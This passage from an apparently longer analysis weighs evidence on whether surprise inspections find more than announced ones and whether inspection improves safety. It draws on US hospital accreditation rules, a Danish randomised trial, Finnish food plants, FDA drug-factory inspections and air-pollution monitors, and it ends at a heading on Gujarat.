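GAO was not convinced, because the Joint Commission had used volunteers and hospitals it selected itself, sent an observer from head office with every surveyor, and evaluated the results itself. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial inspection are probably not the worst ones, so the choice of hospitals may not account for much of the difference. The observers are a more serious problem, since surveyors are likely to be more thorough with someone from head office beside them. A Joint Commission official also told GAO that the tracers and the computer program were meant to make surveyors more consistent, not necessarily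 to help them find more.

This pilot tested the new survey method, not the removal of notice. Even if the new surveys did find more, that would not show an effect of removing notice, because the method had been in use for two years before surveys became unannounced.

### How much notice hospitals still got

From 2006, hospitals no longer knew the date of their next survey, but they could still narrow it down. The window ran from 18 to 36 months after the last survey, so hospitals would have to be ready for a year and a half if accreditors used all of it.

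In practice, the window was often much narrower. CMS describes the problem in section III.C of *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a rule it published in June 2026 for all nine accreditors it has approved. They generally survey their clients every 32 to 36 months, which leaves a window of four months. Some hospitals and other facilities told CMS that they could predict the visit more closely than that, for several reasons:

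- Some accreditors came in the same week or month of every cycle.
- Accreditors let facilities name "blackout" dates on which they didn't want a survey, which narrowed down the dates that remained.
- Shortly before a survey, an accreditor might ask for payment or check the facility's address, and staff learned to recognise the sign.
- Some accreditors gave up to 60 minutes' notice on the day itself.

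Surveying so late in the cycle also leaves faults undiscovered for longer. With a window of 32 to 36 months, a fault goes undiscovered for an average of 17 months before the next survey, compared with 14 months for the full window. The narrow window is cheaper, though, because surveying every 34 months on average instead of every 27 takes about a fifth fewer surveys.

None of these practices was clearly legal even before the new rule. CMS already required accreditors' surveys to be unannounced, and told accreditors in a 2009 memorandum that giving notice broke its regulations. It wrote to them again in 2023 about notice and blackout dates. The 2026 rule defines an unannounced survey in the regulations as one conducted "without any prior notice of any type", and says accreditors must schedule their surveys so that the facility can't predict them. The definition takes effect on 16 June 2027.

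### Hospitals' objections and CMS's answers

Most of the comments that CMS received on the definition supported it. Those who objected were mainly worried about security and staffing.

On security, they argued that impostors had used fake credentials to get into health facilities, and that violence against health workers was increasing. Advance notice lets a hospital tell its security staff and receptionists whom to expect. One commenter said the Joint Commission gives this notice by sending an agenda, a letter, and the surveyors' photographs and biographies before the visit.

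CMS replied that state surveyors give no notice, and that the facilities they inspect hadn't reported any impostors. Surveyors can show the same photographs and letters at the door, and the hospital can make them wait while it checks who they are. Some accreditors already upload the documents to a private website as the team walks in. Accreditors also investigate complaints without notice, so hospitals must already have a way to handle unexpected surveyors. This seems a good answer, because checking identities takes a few minutes at reception and doesn't require the wards to know in advance.

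Unannounced inspections make staffing harder because someone has to escort the surveyors, find documents and answer questions while patients still need care. Some small and rural facilities share specialists, such as infection-control staff, with other sites. One commenter asked for 24 hours' notice so that the right people could be there, and thought this was too short for a hospital to change the outcome. Others wanted to keep blackout dates because they were short of staff after the pandemic.

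CMS expects surveyors to work around these problems. They can start with other tasks until a manager arrives, interview an absent specialist by telephone, and let a nurse break off to see patients. CMS also argued that a day's notice would be enough for a hospital to put more staff on duty and clean areas it would otherwise have left. An accreditor may avoid a day when a survey would be pointless, for example when the only surgeon at a small clinic is away, but it must make that decision itself. Accreditors may also keep asking facilities about opening hours and surgery schedules, as long as they vary when they ask. CMS suggested contacting facilities at random times between six months and two weeks before the survey.

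Neither side offered measurements of what hospitals do with an hour's warning. The Las Vegas kitchen example suggests even a few minutes' warning can matter for faults staff can fix quickly. In a hospital, these might include trolleys blocking a corridor or an unlocked drug cupboard. An hour isn't long enough to retrain nurses or catch up on months of missing sprinkler inspections.

The bigger problem is probably that hospitals can predict the month. CMS gives examples of what facilities do before a survey, including painting, refusing staff leave and going back over medical records. A hospital needs days or weeks for most of these. The new definition should stop accreditors from coming in the same week every time, but it doesn't set a minimum length for the window. The 36-month limit between surveys also remains, and CMS accepts that this makes surveys somewhat predictable.

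Some accreditors sell consulting, including mock surveys, to the hospitals they accredit. The rule also bars them from doing this before a hospital's first accreditation survey or, with some exceptions, in the 12 months before a later one. CMS reasons that advice so close to a survey may lead only to quick, temporary fixes. Hospitals can still buy a mock survey from an independent consultant at any time.

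### Did accreditors miss fewer deficiencies?

CMS's regular measure of what accreditors miss has been the disparity rate. GAO explains it with an example in which state surveyors check 200 hospitals and find serious deficiencies at 60, but the accreditor has found them at only 22 of those. The disparity rate is then

(60 - 22) / 200 = 19 per cent.

At the time, a rate of 20 per cent or more triggered a review of the accreditor's authority, although CMS couldn't apply this threshold to the Joint Commission's hospital programme. The threshold had no empirical basis. A CMS official told GAO that the agency chose 20 per cent because it thought Congress would accept it.

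The disparity rate is easy to misread because it divides by all the hospitals checked, including those where nobody found anything wrong. GAO points out that if state surveyors found serious deficiencies at 14 of 79 hospitals and the accreditor missed every one, the rate would be 18 per cent and the accreditor would pass. The rate is really two numbers multiplied together:

disparity rate = share of hospitals where the state finds a serious deficiency × share of those that the accreditor missed.

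For GAO's 500 hospitals this is 157/500 × 123/157, or 123/500, which is 24.6 per cent.

The table compares the years in GAO's study with the last two full years before the pandemic. The early rates are calculated from GAO's counts, and the later ones come from CMS's 2026 rule.

| Fiscal year | Accreditors covered | Hospitals checked | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Joint Commission | 184 | 27% |
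| 2001 | Joint Commission | 204 | 24% |
| 2002 | Joint Commission | 112 | 22% |
| 2018 | All | 107 | 47% |
| 2019 | All | 99 | 42% |

The rate for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, was 46 per cent in 2019. People sometimes mistake this for the rate for all hospitals.

On the face of it, accreditors did much worse after their surveys became unannounced. The rise is too large to be a fluke of sampling. If the 99 hospitals in 2019 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 32 and 52 per cent, still well above the earlier figures. (The fall from 47 to 42 per cent could easily be chance.)

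But the rise doesn't show that accreditors were missing a larger share of the deficiencies. A deficiency counts as missed only if state surveyors find it, so the disparity rate can't be higher than the share of hospitals they checked where they found a serious one. That share was 31 per cent in GAO's study and must have been at least 42 per cent in 2019. This increase alone would push up the disparity rate.

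We can't tell from the disparity rate alone whether accreditors had improved or got worse by 2019. If they still missed the deficiencies at 78 per cent of the hospitals where state surveyors found them, a disparity rate of 42 per cent would mean that state surveyors found serious deficiencies at 54 per cent of hospitals. If the real share was higher, accreditors had improved, and if it was lower, they had got worse.

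State surveyors found more, possibly because hospitals got worse, the surveyors got stricter, or the sample included more hospitals from strict states. The end of announced surveys could also have contributed. When hospitals prepared for a known date, some of the improvement may have lasted until the state surveyors came a few weeks later. Without that preparation, state surveyors would see more faults, and the disparity rate could rise even if accreditors were as observant as before.

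The definition of a miss also seems to have changed. In GAO's study, CMS looked for any comparable breach of the Joint Commission's own standards. Under the later definition, the accreditor had to have recorded the fault as equally serious, and a single miss made the whole survey count against it. Some of these misses may therefore be disagreements about severity. CMS mentions in its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) that accreditors have sometimes recorded a fault at too low a level. A hospital isn't necessarily safer if its accreditor notices a serious fault but records it as minor, but surprise visits wouldn't solve that problem.

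Data from the years around the change are little help, because CMS had just cut the number of hospitals it checked. It aimed to have state surveyors re-inspect 227 hospitals in 2002 but only 72 in 2004. Of those 72 visits, 17 were to take place halfway through the cycle and so can't be compared with an accreditation survey. That left 55 comparable visits, and the number was also 55 in 2007. With a sample of 55, a true rate of 25 per cent could easily be measured as anywhere from 14 to 36 per cent. GAO had recommended returning to the larger sample but later recorded that CMS didn't have the money.

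Thirteen years after the 2006 change, accreditors were still missing at least one problem that state surveyors considered serious at about two in five of the hospitals checked. To isolate the effect of surprise, researchers would need to assign unannounced inspections at random, as a Danish trial did, or study outcomes that surveyors don't record, such as patient deaths during survey weeks.

### Watching the surveyors instead

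CMS suspended the second inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the 2026 rule abolishes them. Observers will instead accompany the accreditor's surveyors during their inspections. Hospitals and accreditors had asked for this change. Under the old system, some hospitals had two full inspections within 60 days, and the second team could find faults that had appeared since the first inspection or miss ones that the hospital had since fixed.

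The new measure is the "process disparity rate", the share of Medicare conditions that surveyors should examine but do not. Observers count both the conditions that should be examined and those the surveyors do examine. If the surveyors examine 75 out of 100, the rate is 25 per cent.

Watching surveyors work can show why accreditors miss problems, which a second inspection can't. The failures observers saw had little to do with whether the hospital expected a survey. During a pilot in 2018 and 2019, surveyors stuck to a strict timetable even when a problem needed more investigation. Some went through yes-or-no checklists, or accepted a staff member's word that the facility complied without checking. On other visits, CMS staff saw one accreditor's team review the personnel files of only two employees, neither of them a registered nurse. Another team found that nurses weren't recording who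 had handled narcotic drugs, but didn't interview anyone in the pharmacy.

However, the new measure has the serious weakness that it records whether surveyors examine a condition, not whether they notice that the hospital fails it. At the 11 hospitals in the pilot, the average process disparity rate was 10 per cent, so surveyors examined about nine-tenths of what they should have. In roughly the same period, by the old measure, accreditors missed serious deficiencies at more than 40 per cent of hospitals. The pilot was very small, but an accreditor could clearly do well on the new measure and still miss many deficiencies.

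Accreditors' surveyors may behave differently when they know they are being observed, just as hospitals could when surveys were announced. GAO found in 1999 that state nursing home surveyors may work more attentively when federal surveyors are watching. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams to be observed, but it saw few of the same surveyors twice and concluded that this wasn't happening. Ordinary surveyors may still have been more careful than usual while CMS was watching.

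Under the rule, observers should arrive without notice to either the accreditor or the hospital. In the pilot, CMS told accreditors in advance so that the two teams could enter together, and even then surveys were often rescheduled or cancelled at the last minute. CMS hasn't solved this scheduling problem and may not always enforce the no-notice requirement. State agencies will still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, but the hospitals that draw complaints aren't a representative sample. CMS will therefore have no routine second inspection to show whether accreditors miss fewer problems once the stricter definition of "unannounced" takes effect in 2027.

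## Do surprise inspections find more than announced ones?

The best test so far comes from Denmark. The Danish Institute for Quality and Accreditation in Healthcare accredits the country's public hospitals, and until 2014 it had always announced its surveys. Doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients, and critics said that surveyors saw an "arranged reality". The institute therefore paid for a randomised trial, reported in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017).

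### The Danish trial

A hospital that knows it is due for a surprise survey can get ready early, so the researchers had to mislead the hospitals about the timing. They gave all 23 hospitals a date for a meeting between managers and surveyors. Such a meeting normally comes straight after a survey, so each hospital expected the surveyors in the two days before it. The surveyors came on those two days at 11 randomly chosen hospitals, and about three months early at the other 12.

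Nine surveyors carried out all the inspections, in randomly formed pairs of a doctor and a nurse. The trial's published plan, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (2015), required every surveyor to visit hospitals in both groups, so that a strict surveyor couldn't distort the comparison by visiting only one group. The surveyors used tracers, as the Joint Commission does, and rated each department they visited on 113 indicators. This produced 16,202 ratings, or about 700 per hospital.

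Most of the ratings came from indicators with a four-point scale. On these, the surprise group complied fully in 95.93 per cent of cases and the announced group in 96.36 per cent. After adjusting for the mix of indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated that compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower in the surprise group, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.51 points lower to 1.31 points higher. If notice made no difference, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.54).

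Surprise surveys found slightly more faults than announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Surveyors recorded something short of full compliance in 340 of 8,519 ratings in the surprise group (4.0 per cent) and 271 of 7,683 in the announced group (3.5 per cent). The paper's abstract implies the opposite, because it gives the difference as minus 0.6 points in the risk of observing *non-compliance*. The results section gives the same figure as a difference in *compliance*, which matches the raw counts.

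The results for more serious faults were similar. Eight of the standards are so important for patient safety that a hospital can lose its normal accreditation for anything less than full compliance. Every hospital complied fully with two of them. On the other six, surveyors recorded faults in 2.6 per cent of ratings in the surprise group and 1.9 per cent in the announced group, a difference that could again be due to chance. On the four-point scale, outright failures made up 1.3 per cent of ratings in the surprise group and 0.9 per cent in the announced group. The researchers didn't test that difference separately, and with so few hospitals, one or two bad ones could have produced it.

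### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The researchers had expected surveyors to find faults in 5 per cent of ratings with notice and 10 per cent without. Their interval excludes a gap of five points, but it still allows large relative differences because Danish hospitals had so few faults to begin with. At the upper end of the interval, a gap of 2.5 points on a starting rate of 3.5 per cent would mean that surprise surveys recorded about 70 per cent more faults. At the lower end, they would record more than a third fewer.

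The Danish data are consistent with no increase and also with a 40 per cent increase, which was enough for random visits to beat a fixed schedule in the earlier worked example.

The interval may also be too narrow. Departments in one hospital share managers and procedures, so their ratings tend to resemble each other, and 700 ratings from one hospital contain less information than 700 from different hospitals. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if ratings from the same hospital are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. A hospital's m ratings are then equivalent to

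m / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

independent ones. The plan assumed that ρ would be 0.01, which makes 700 ratings equivalent to 88 independent ones. In the trial ρ turned out to be 0.11, which makes them equivalent to nine.

Putting 0.11 into the usual formula gives a margin of about five points on either side of the estimate. With a margin that wide, the trial no longer excludes a five-point gap. Ehlers and colleagues got a margin of about two points by drawing repeated samples from the 23 hospitals and measuring how much the result varied. This method can also allow for the resemblance, but the calculation failed for 22 of the 100 samples, and they used the other 78. The two margins are hard to reconcile. The trial is still reasonable evidence that surprise didn't greatly change what surveyors found in these hospitals, but it's weak evidence against a moderate effect.

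A bigger problem is that the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. The institute normally publishes its accreditation results, but it had agreed that the trial results would stay private and wouldn't count towards accreditation. The researchers had warned in their plan that hospitals might not believe the dates, or might treat the exercise as a rehearsal without consequences, and that the trial would then underestimate the effect of surprise. Ehlers and colleagues later mentioned rumours, which they couldn't confirm, that managers had chosen to do nothing.

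Some hospitals in the surprise group may also have started preparing, since they believed a survey was three months away and accreditors commonly give 6 to 12 months' notice. Any such preparation would have reduced the gap too.

The trial did produce useful evidence on whether surprise surveys are practical. The Danish surveyors reported no trouble finding the people or records they needed, contrary to what American hospitals had feared, and staff in the surprise group generally liked the unannounced surveys. Denmark nevertheless decided to keep announcing its surveys, according to Hinchcliff and colleagues.

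### Does surprise reveal more about care than about paperwork?

In 2009, Australian accreditors tested surveys with two days' notice instead of the usual four months for hospitals and a year for general practices. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) compared the ratings with those from each organisation's last announced survey. The ratings were similar overall, but more organisations would have missed the threshold for accreditation on short notice. Organisations did worse mainly on clinical standards, and about as well as before on administrative ones.

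This pattern is plausible because a complaints procedure looks much the same on any day, whereas nurses can improve how they hand over patients at the end of a shift for a week and then slip back.

The pilots are much weaker evidence than the Danish trial. The 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices had volunteered. The short-notice survey always came second, so any change at the organisation between surveys would look like an effect of notice. The accreditors also picked and trained surveyors specially for the short-notice visits, and those surveyors may have been stricter than the previous ones.

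Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, studied Dutch nursing homes that inspectors visited first unannounced and then by announcement. The unannounced visits revealed neither more risks nor different ones, although the order should have favoured them, since a home could fix problems found on the first visit before the second. Klerks and colleagues still thought that unannounced visits gave a better insight into the care residents received, while announced visits were better for judging how the home was organised. They also searched for earlier research comparing the two kinds of inspection and found only three relevant articles.

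Hinchcliff and colleagues conclude from this literature that surprise may help more with clinical standards than with organisational ones. They base this mostly on the Australian pilots. The Danish trial gives the idea little support, even though 102 of its 113 indicators concerned whether staff put the hospital's guidelines into practice, where, on their view, surprise should have helped most. Australia has since moved its hospitals to short-notice assessment.

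A study of American childcare centres (Fiene 1996, described by Hinchcliff and colleagues) suggests that the average may hide a difference between good and bad organisations. Inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of centres that had had an announced inspection in the previous six months. Centres that had done well in the announced inspection did about as well again, but those that had done badly did even worse.

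Chance alone would have tended to raise the weak centres' scores. Some had probably scored badly because the inspectors came on an unusually bad day, and these should improve at the next visit. The weak centres got worse instead, which makes it more likely that they had been hiding problems. If weak institutions are generally the ones hiding problems, a trial in a country with good hospitals is a poor place to look for an effect of surprise.

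### Finnish food factories

*Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) found a much larger gap in Finnish meat, fish and dairy plants. It compared 2,929 announced routine inspections with 828 unannounced ones, all from 2016 to 2019. Inspectors gave one of the two failing grades 2.4 times as often in unannounced inspections (16.4 per cent) as in announced ones (6.7 per cent).

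However, the factories that received notice were not chosen at random. European law requires food inspections to be unannounced unless notice is necessary, yet Finnish inspectors came unannounced only 22 per cent of the time. Those who did may have been stricter, or may have had doubts about the factory. Kosola and colleagues excluded factories that had failed their previous inspection, which removes the ones inspectors had the most obvious reason to doubt. But among those that had passed, factories with the lower passing grade failed the next inspection about three times as often as those with the top grade. If inspectors were more likely to surprise factories with the lower grade, some of the gap between announced and unannounced inspections would appear even if notice had no effect.

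We can roughly estimate how much selection matters by comparing different kinds of fault. The table shows how many times as common failing grades were in unannounced inspections as in announced ones.

| What inspectors checked | Unannounced compared with announced |
|---|---|
| Display of the last inspection report | 11.7 times |
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 times |
| Staff's protective clothing | 7.8 times |
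| Cleanliness and order of the premises | 4.5 times |
| Maintenance of the premises | 3.1 times |
| The factory's own sampling and tests | 2.2 times |

A factory can easily fix the faults at the top in a morning. Decayed floors and walls take longer to repair, but failing grades for maintenance were still three times as common in unannounced inspections. This suggests that unannounced inspections went to worse factories, or that the inspectors were stricter. Advance notice probably explains much of the additional gap for items like storage and clothing. This split is approximate, because a factory with enough warning could do some repairs, and failing grades for any single item were rare.

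Dairies received the top grade about equally often with and without notice. They failed only five of their 91 unannounced inspections, too few for a useful comparison of failures. Meat and fish plants had more faults and larger gaps between announced and unannounced results, which fits the childcare finding that surprise matters most where standards are low.

### Drug factories in India and China

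A foreign drug factory has far more to lose from an inspection than a Danish hospital in a trial, because it can lose access to the American market if it fails one by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA almost always arrives unannounced at factories in the United States, but GAO found in 2019 that the FDA announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead.

India was an exception between January 2014 and August 2015, when the FDA reduced its notice there to one business day or less (GAO, *Drug Safety*, 2022). The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) reports in an extract from her book *Bottle of Lies* that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious verdict rose by almost 60 per cent.

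The first of these inspections was at a factory belonging to Ranbaxy, a company that had pleaded guilty the year before to seven felonies related to falsified quality data. The FDA had planned to arrive on a Monday. An official feared that the date had leaked, so two investigators went on the Sunday instead. They found dozens of workers preparing for Monday by backdating records of training, cleaning and laboratory tests. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge.

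This is unusually direct evidence that advance notice can help a factory hide faults. If the investigators had kept to the original date, they would probably have seen a complete set of records. But the factory was an obvious suspect, so the case doesn't show how common such forgery was.

The 60 per cent rise covers more factories, since Eban describes the new policy as applying to all inspections in India, not just those of suspects. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides notice. Companies had previously arranged the investigators' travel, and some had taken them golfing and to the Taj Mahal. The FDA now made its own arrangements, and investigators may have been stricter without such favours. They had also just learned from the Ranbaxy case what kind of fraud to look for.

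The FDA was also changing how it chose factories. Until 2012, it often inspected a foreign factory because a company had applied to sell a new drug. A law passed that year required the agency to choose factories for routine inspection by risk, according to GAO. If this brought worse factories into the sample, serious verdicts would have become more common even with 12 weeks' notice.

The FDA told GAO that it ended the initiative partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for evaluating it. Eban points instead to political pressure on the agency to approve more cheap medicines. The FDA could have measured the effect of notice by announcing half of the inspections, chosen at random, and keeping everything else the same.

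Congress later gave the FDA $3.5 million for new pilots in India and China to increase its use of unannounced and short-notice inspections. At GAO's urging, the FDA planned the evaluation in advance this time. The pilot began in India in March 2022. In January 2025 the FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that some months later the agency had completed about 62 per cent of the planned inspections.

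In May 2025, before the pilot had finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign firms had advance warning. This comparison can't show how much more surprise inspections find, because foreign and American factories differ in many other ways. It does show that inspectors still find many faults when firms have weeks of notice.

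The share of FDA inspections that are unannounced has risen quickly. In the agency's India office, it rose from 47 per cent in the financial year 2025 to 87 per cent in the part of 2026 for which the FDA has given figures. In its China office, it rose from 19 to 61 per cent.

### Surprise and suspicion

The figures from this expansion will be easy to misread, because regulators have often used surprise inspections where they already suspected a problem. The law firm AGG notes in *Surprise, Surprise* that the FDA has often reserved unannounced foreign inspections for suspected "bad actors". According to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, the agency also normally announces routine clinical trial inspections but not those that follow a complaint.

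Selection of this kind can produce large differences. *Machine-learned epidemiology* reports a test of a computer system that picks out restaurants likely to be making people ill. Inspectors judged 52.3 per cent of the restaurants it picked unsafe, compared with 22.7 per cent in routine inspections. Choosing different restaurants thus raised the rate by a factor of 2.3, almost the same ratio as between unannounced and announced inspections in Finland.

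As the FDA extends surprise visits to ordinary factories, the share of those visits that end in a serious verdict may well fall, because these factories are better than the ones it used to surprise. Such a fall would not show that surprise had stopped working. The earlier surprise visits went to worse factories, so surprise also can't be credited with the whole difference between their results and those of the earlier announced visits.

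Differences between inspectors can also distort the comparison. In 2024, the leaders of a congressional committee complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the FDA's foreign programme. A fair comparison therefore requires the same inspectors to make both announced and unannounced visits, as the Danish surveyors did.

### When surprise should find more

Notice hides a fault only if staff are able to deal with it in time and have a reason to bother. As a rough model,

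share of faults hidden = share that staff could fix or conceal in time × share of those that they do.

In the worked example, surprise inspections find more than announced ones only once staff hide nearly 30 per cent of the faults. If staff could hide half of the faults in the time available, they would have to hide 57 per cent of that half to reach this threshold. If they could hide only a quarter, they would not reach it even by hiding all of that quarter.

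Both shares were probably high at the Ranbaxy factory, where workers could forge a record in minutes and the company stood to lose its American sales. In the Danish trial the second share was probably low, since nothing depended on the result. Surprise inspections should therefore reveal more when the regulator can impose serious penalties and when it relies on records that the organisation writes itself. Surprise should make little difference to finding lasting faults, such as the missing emergency lights at the Alabama hospital, or faults that the inspectors wouldn't recognise even on an unannounced visit.

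The length of the notice matters because it limits what staff can do before the inspection. Kosola and colleagues cite a study of food businesses by Nwako (2017), in which a day's notice affected grades but an hour's notice didn't. An hour still gave managers time to make practical arrangements for the visit. This supports the accreditors who wanted to keep a short warning on the day, although the Las Vegas kitchens are evidence against their position.

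Surprise is also hardest to achieve where it would be most useful. Indian drug companies had good reason to find out when the FDA was coming. Hotel staff passed on investigators' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared information in a WhatsApp group. Information also leaked from the FDA's own India office, so the official in charge of the programme arranged travel through the American embassy instead. A regulator that doesn't announce its inspections may still unknowingly give several days' notice by booking inspectors into their usual hotel.

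Since weak organisations seem to gain most from notice, an overseer with few inspectors could save its surprise visits for sites that have done badly before. Hinchcliff and colleagues suggest a version of this for Australian hospitals, with short-notice or unannounced follow-ups on the standards that a hospital did poorly on. But the overseer would then know little about how much its announced visits miss at sites with good records, some of which may just be better at preparing. It could find out by also making unannounced visits to a few of those sites, chosen at random.

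## Does inspection make organisations safer, or only while inspectors are present?

To test whether inspection makes organisations safer, researchers have looked at outcomes that inspectors don't record themselves, such as deaths, injuries, air pollution and bad loans.

### Deaths during hospital survey weeks

Joint Commission surveys of US hospitals are now unannounced, so patients cannot know whether surveyors will be present when they are admitted. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this to compare Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Of the 244,787 admissions in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the 1,462,339 admissions in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

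After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.22. That is about 290 fewer deaths, or one for every seven hospitals surveyed, though the interval runs from about 25 to 540. When they randomly reshuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, the real dates gave a larger fall in deaths than 99.5 per cent of the shuffles, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

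Hospitals don't seem to have achieved this by turning away difficult cases. Patients in survey weeks had similar characteristics and reasons for admission, and the survey week had almost exactly as many admissions as the average of the six comparison weeks. Hospitals also couldn't improve their figures by discharging dying patients, because the 30-day count includes deaths at home.

The comparison may understate the effect. Many hospitals could guess the month of their survey, so their staff may also have been more careful than usual in some of the comparison weeks.

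In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. The adjusted fall was 0.38 points, three times the overall fall, but its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.74 points, so teaching hospitals may have responded no more than the rest.

It isn't clear what staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut bacterium, in deaths from cardiac arrest in hospital, or in two standard measures of avoidable harm, although Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) mentions a small reduction in preventable complications after surgery. Jena, who is also a hospital doctor, called a survey "an enormous fire drill" and had thought the distraction might make care worse. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article,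 the team's best guess is that doctors and nurses were generally more vigilant.

The lack of change in the safety measures is only weak evidence against a real effect. Deaths fell by about 2 per cent of their usual rate. For a complication that affects one patient in a hundred, chance alone would typically move the rate by about as much, even with samples of this size. So infections could have fallen by the same proportion as deaths without the researchers being able to tell.

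If the effect is real, being observed improves care, which is an argument for having inspectors present more often. It would also mean that care in a normal week is worse than the care surveyors see. Unannounced visits stop a hospital from preparing in advance, but staff can still be more careful once surveyors arrive, so even these visits don't show ordinary care.

### What happened when air monitors closed

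Mortality went back up once the surveyors had left. The effect of monitoring on air pollution is similarly short-lived. Zou had found that air was slightly cleaner on the days when monitoring stations take samples. Zou also studied 490 stations that had sampled every sixth day before they closed. The EPA's sampling calendar continued after the closures, so Zou could still tell on which days those stations would have sampled.

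While these stations were open, pollution around them was about 2.1 per cent higher on the days between samples than on sampling days. After they closed, the gap disappeared. Relative to pollution around similar stations in the same state that stayed open, pollution rose on the former sampling days and hardly changed on the others. The stations had made one day in six slightly cleaner, with no lasting improvement. With the average gap of 1.6 per cent, one cleaner day in six lowers pollution over the whole six-day cycle by less than 0.3 per cent.

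Local governments seem to have contributed to this. They issue public warnings on days when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a sampling day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Measurement seems to change behaviour only when something depends on the result. More than 800 other stations measured hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but no legal limit applied to their readings. Zou found no gap between sampling days and other days around these stations. The Danish hospitals in the trial of surprise surveys also had little to lose from a poor result.

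More frequent sampling may help, but doubling the frequency may not be enough. At stations that sample every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and could have been zero. Keeping pollution down every third day is presumably harder than every sixth. But Zou found a response at three-day stations far from any daily monitor, and the EPA's inspector general later found a clear gap at stations on that cycle.

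The lack of a six-day pattern around daily stations shows that continuous measurement gives a more accurate picture of air quality. Zou's method compares different days in the same place, so it can't show whether daily monitoring also makes the air cleaner on all of them.

Continuous measurement can also fail if the organisation being monitored controls the instrument. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 air monitors went offline when local governments forecast bad air. Most monitors showed no sign of this, but 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors that followed this suspicious pattern. Local agencies there may have found a way to evade even daily monitoring.

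### Injuries in the years after an inspection

Some improvements last after the inspectors leave. California's workplace safety inspectors chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited, using workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006 to measure injuries. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent and the cost of claims by 26 per cent, relative to the uninspected firms. Sales and employment did not change detectably.

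The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The researchers never saw the full list from which inspectors drew their random sample, so they picked comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry and region. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

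The same researchers later studied a proper lottery, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate and chose at random which to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Those that OSHA chose had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in fourteen (p = 0.07).

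The lottery understates the effect of an actual inspection. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces they had chosen, and within the next three years they also inspected 24 per cent of those they hadn't. The lottery thus changed the share of workplaces inspected by roughly 56 percentage points. A rough correction gives

3 / (0.80 - 0.24) ≈ 5 per cent.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a larger effect in their published analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9 per cent. The longer period and a different way of handling the late inspections probably explain much of the difference. There is fairly good evidence that the effect lasts, but its size is uncertain.

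Even a small effect would be worth having. Arnold Ventures cautiously estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost it about $4,250, excluding what firms spent on repairs.

One plausible reason safety lasted in factories but faded within weeks in hospitals is that a machine guard keeps protecting workers after the inspector leaves, whereas extra care at the bedside takes effort every day. This is a guess, because the studies don't record what each firm changed.

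Accreditation is also supposed to produce lasting changes in hospitals, by making them adopt better procedures. The systematic review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five did not, and none concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. Some of these studies compare hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Such comparisons are weak evidence of what accreditation does, because a well-run hospital would probably have fewer deaths even if no accreditor visited.

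*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study, avoids this problem by following the same hospitals over time. Deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after accreditation, but they might have fallen anyway as treatment improved. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, an evaluation that tried to allow for such trends, found no significant improvement and possibly higher mortality. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, although the evaluators doubted that this explained the whole result.

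### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

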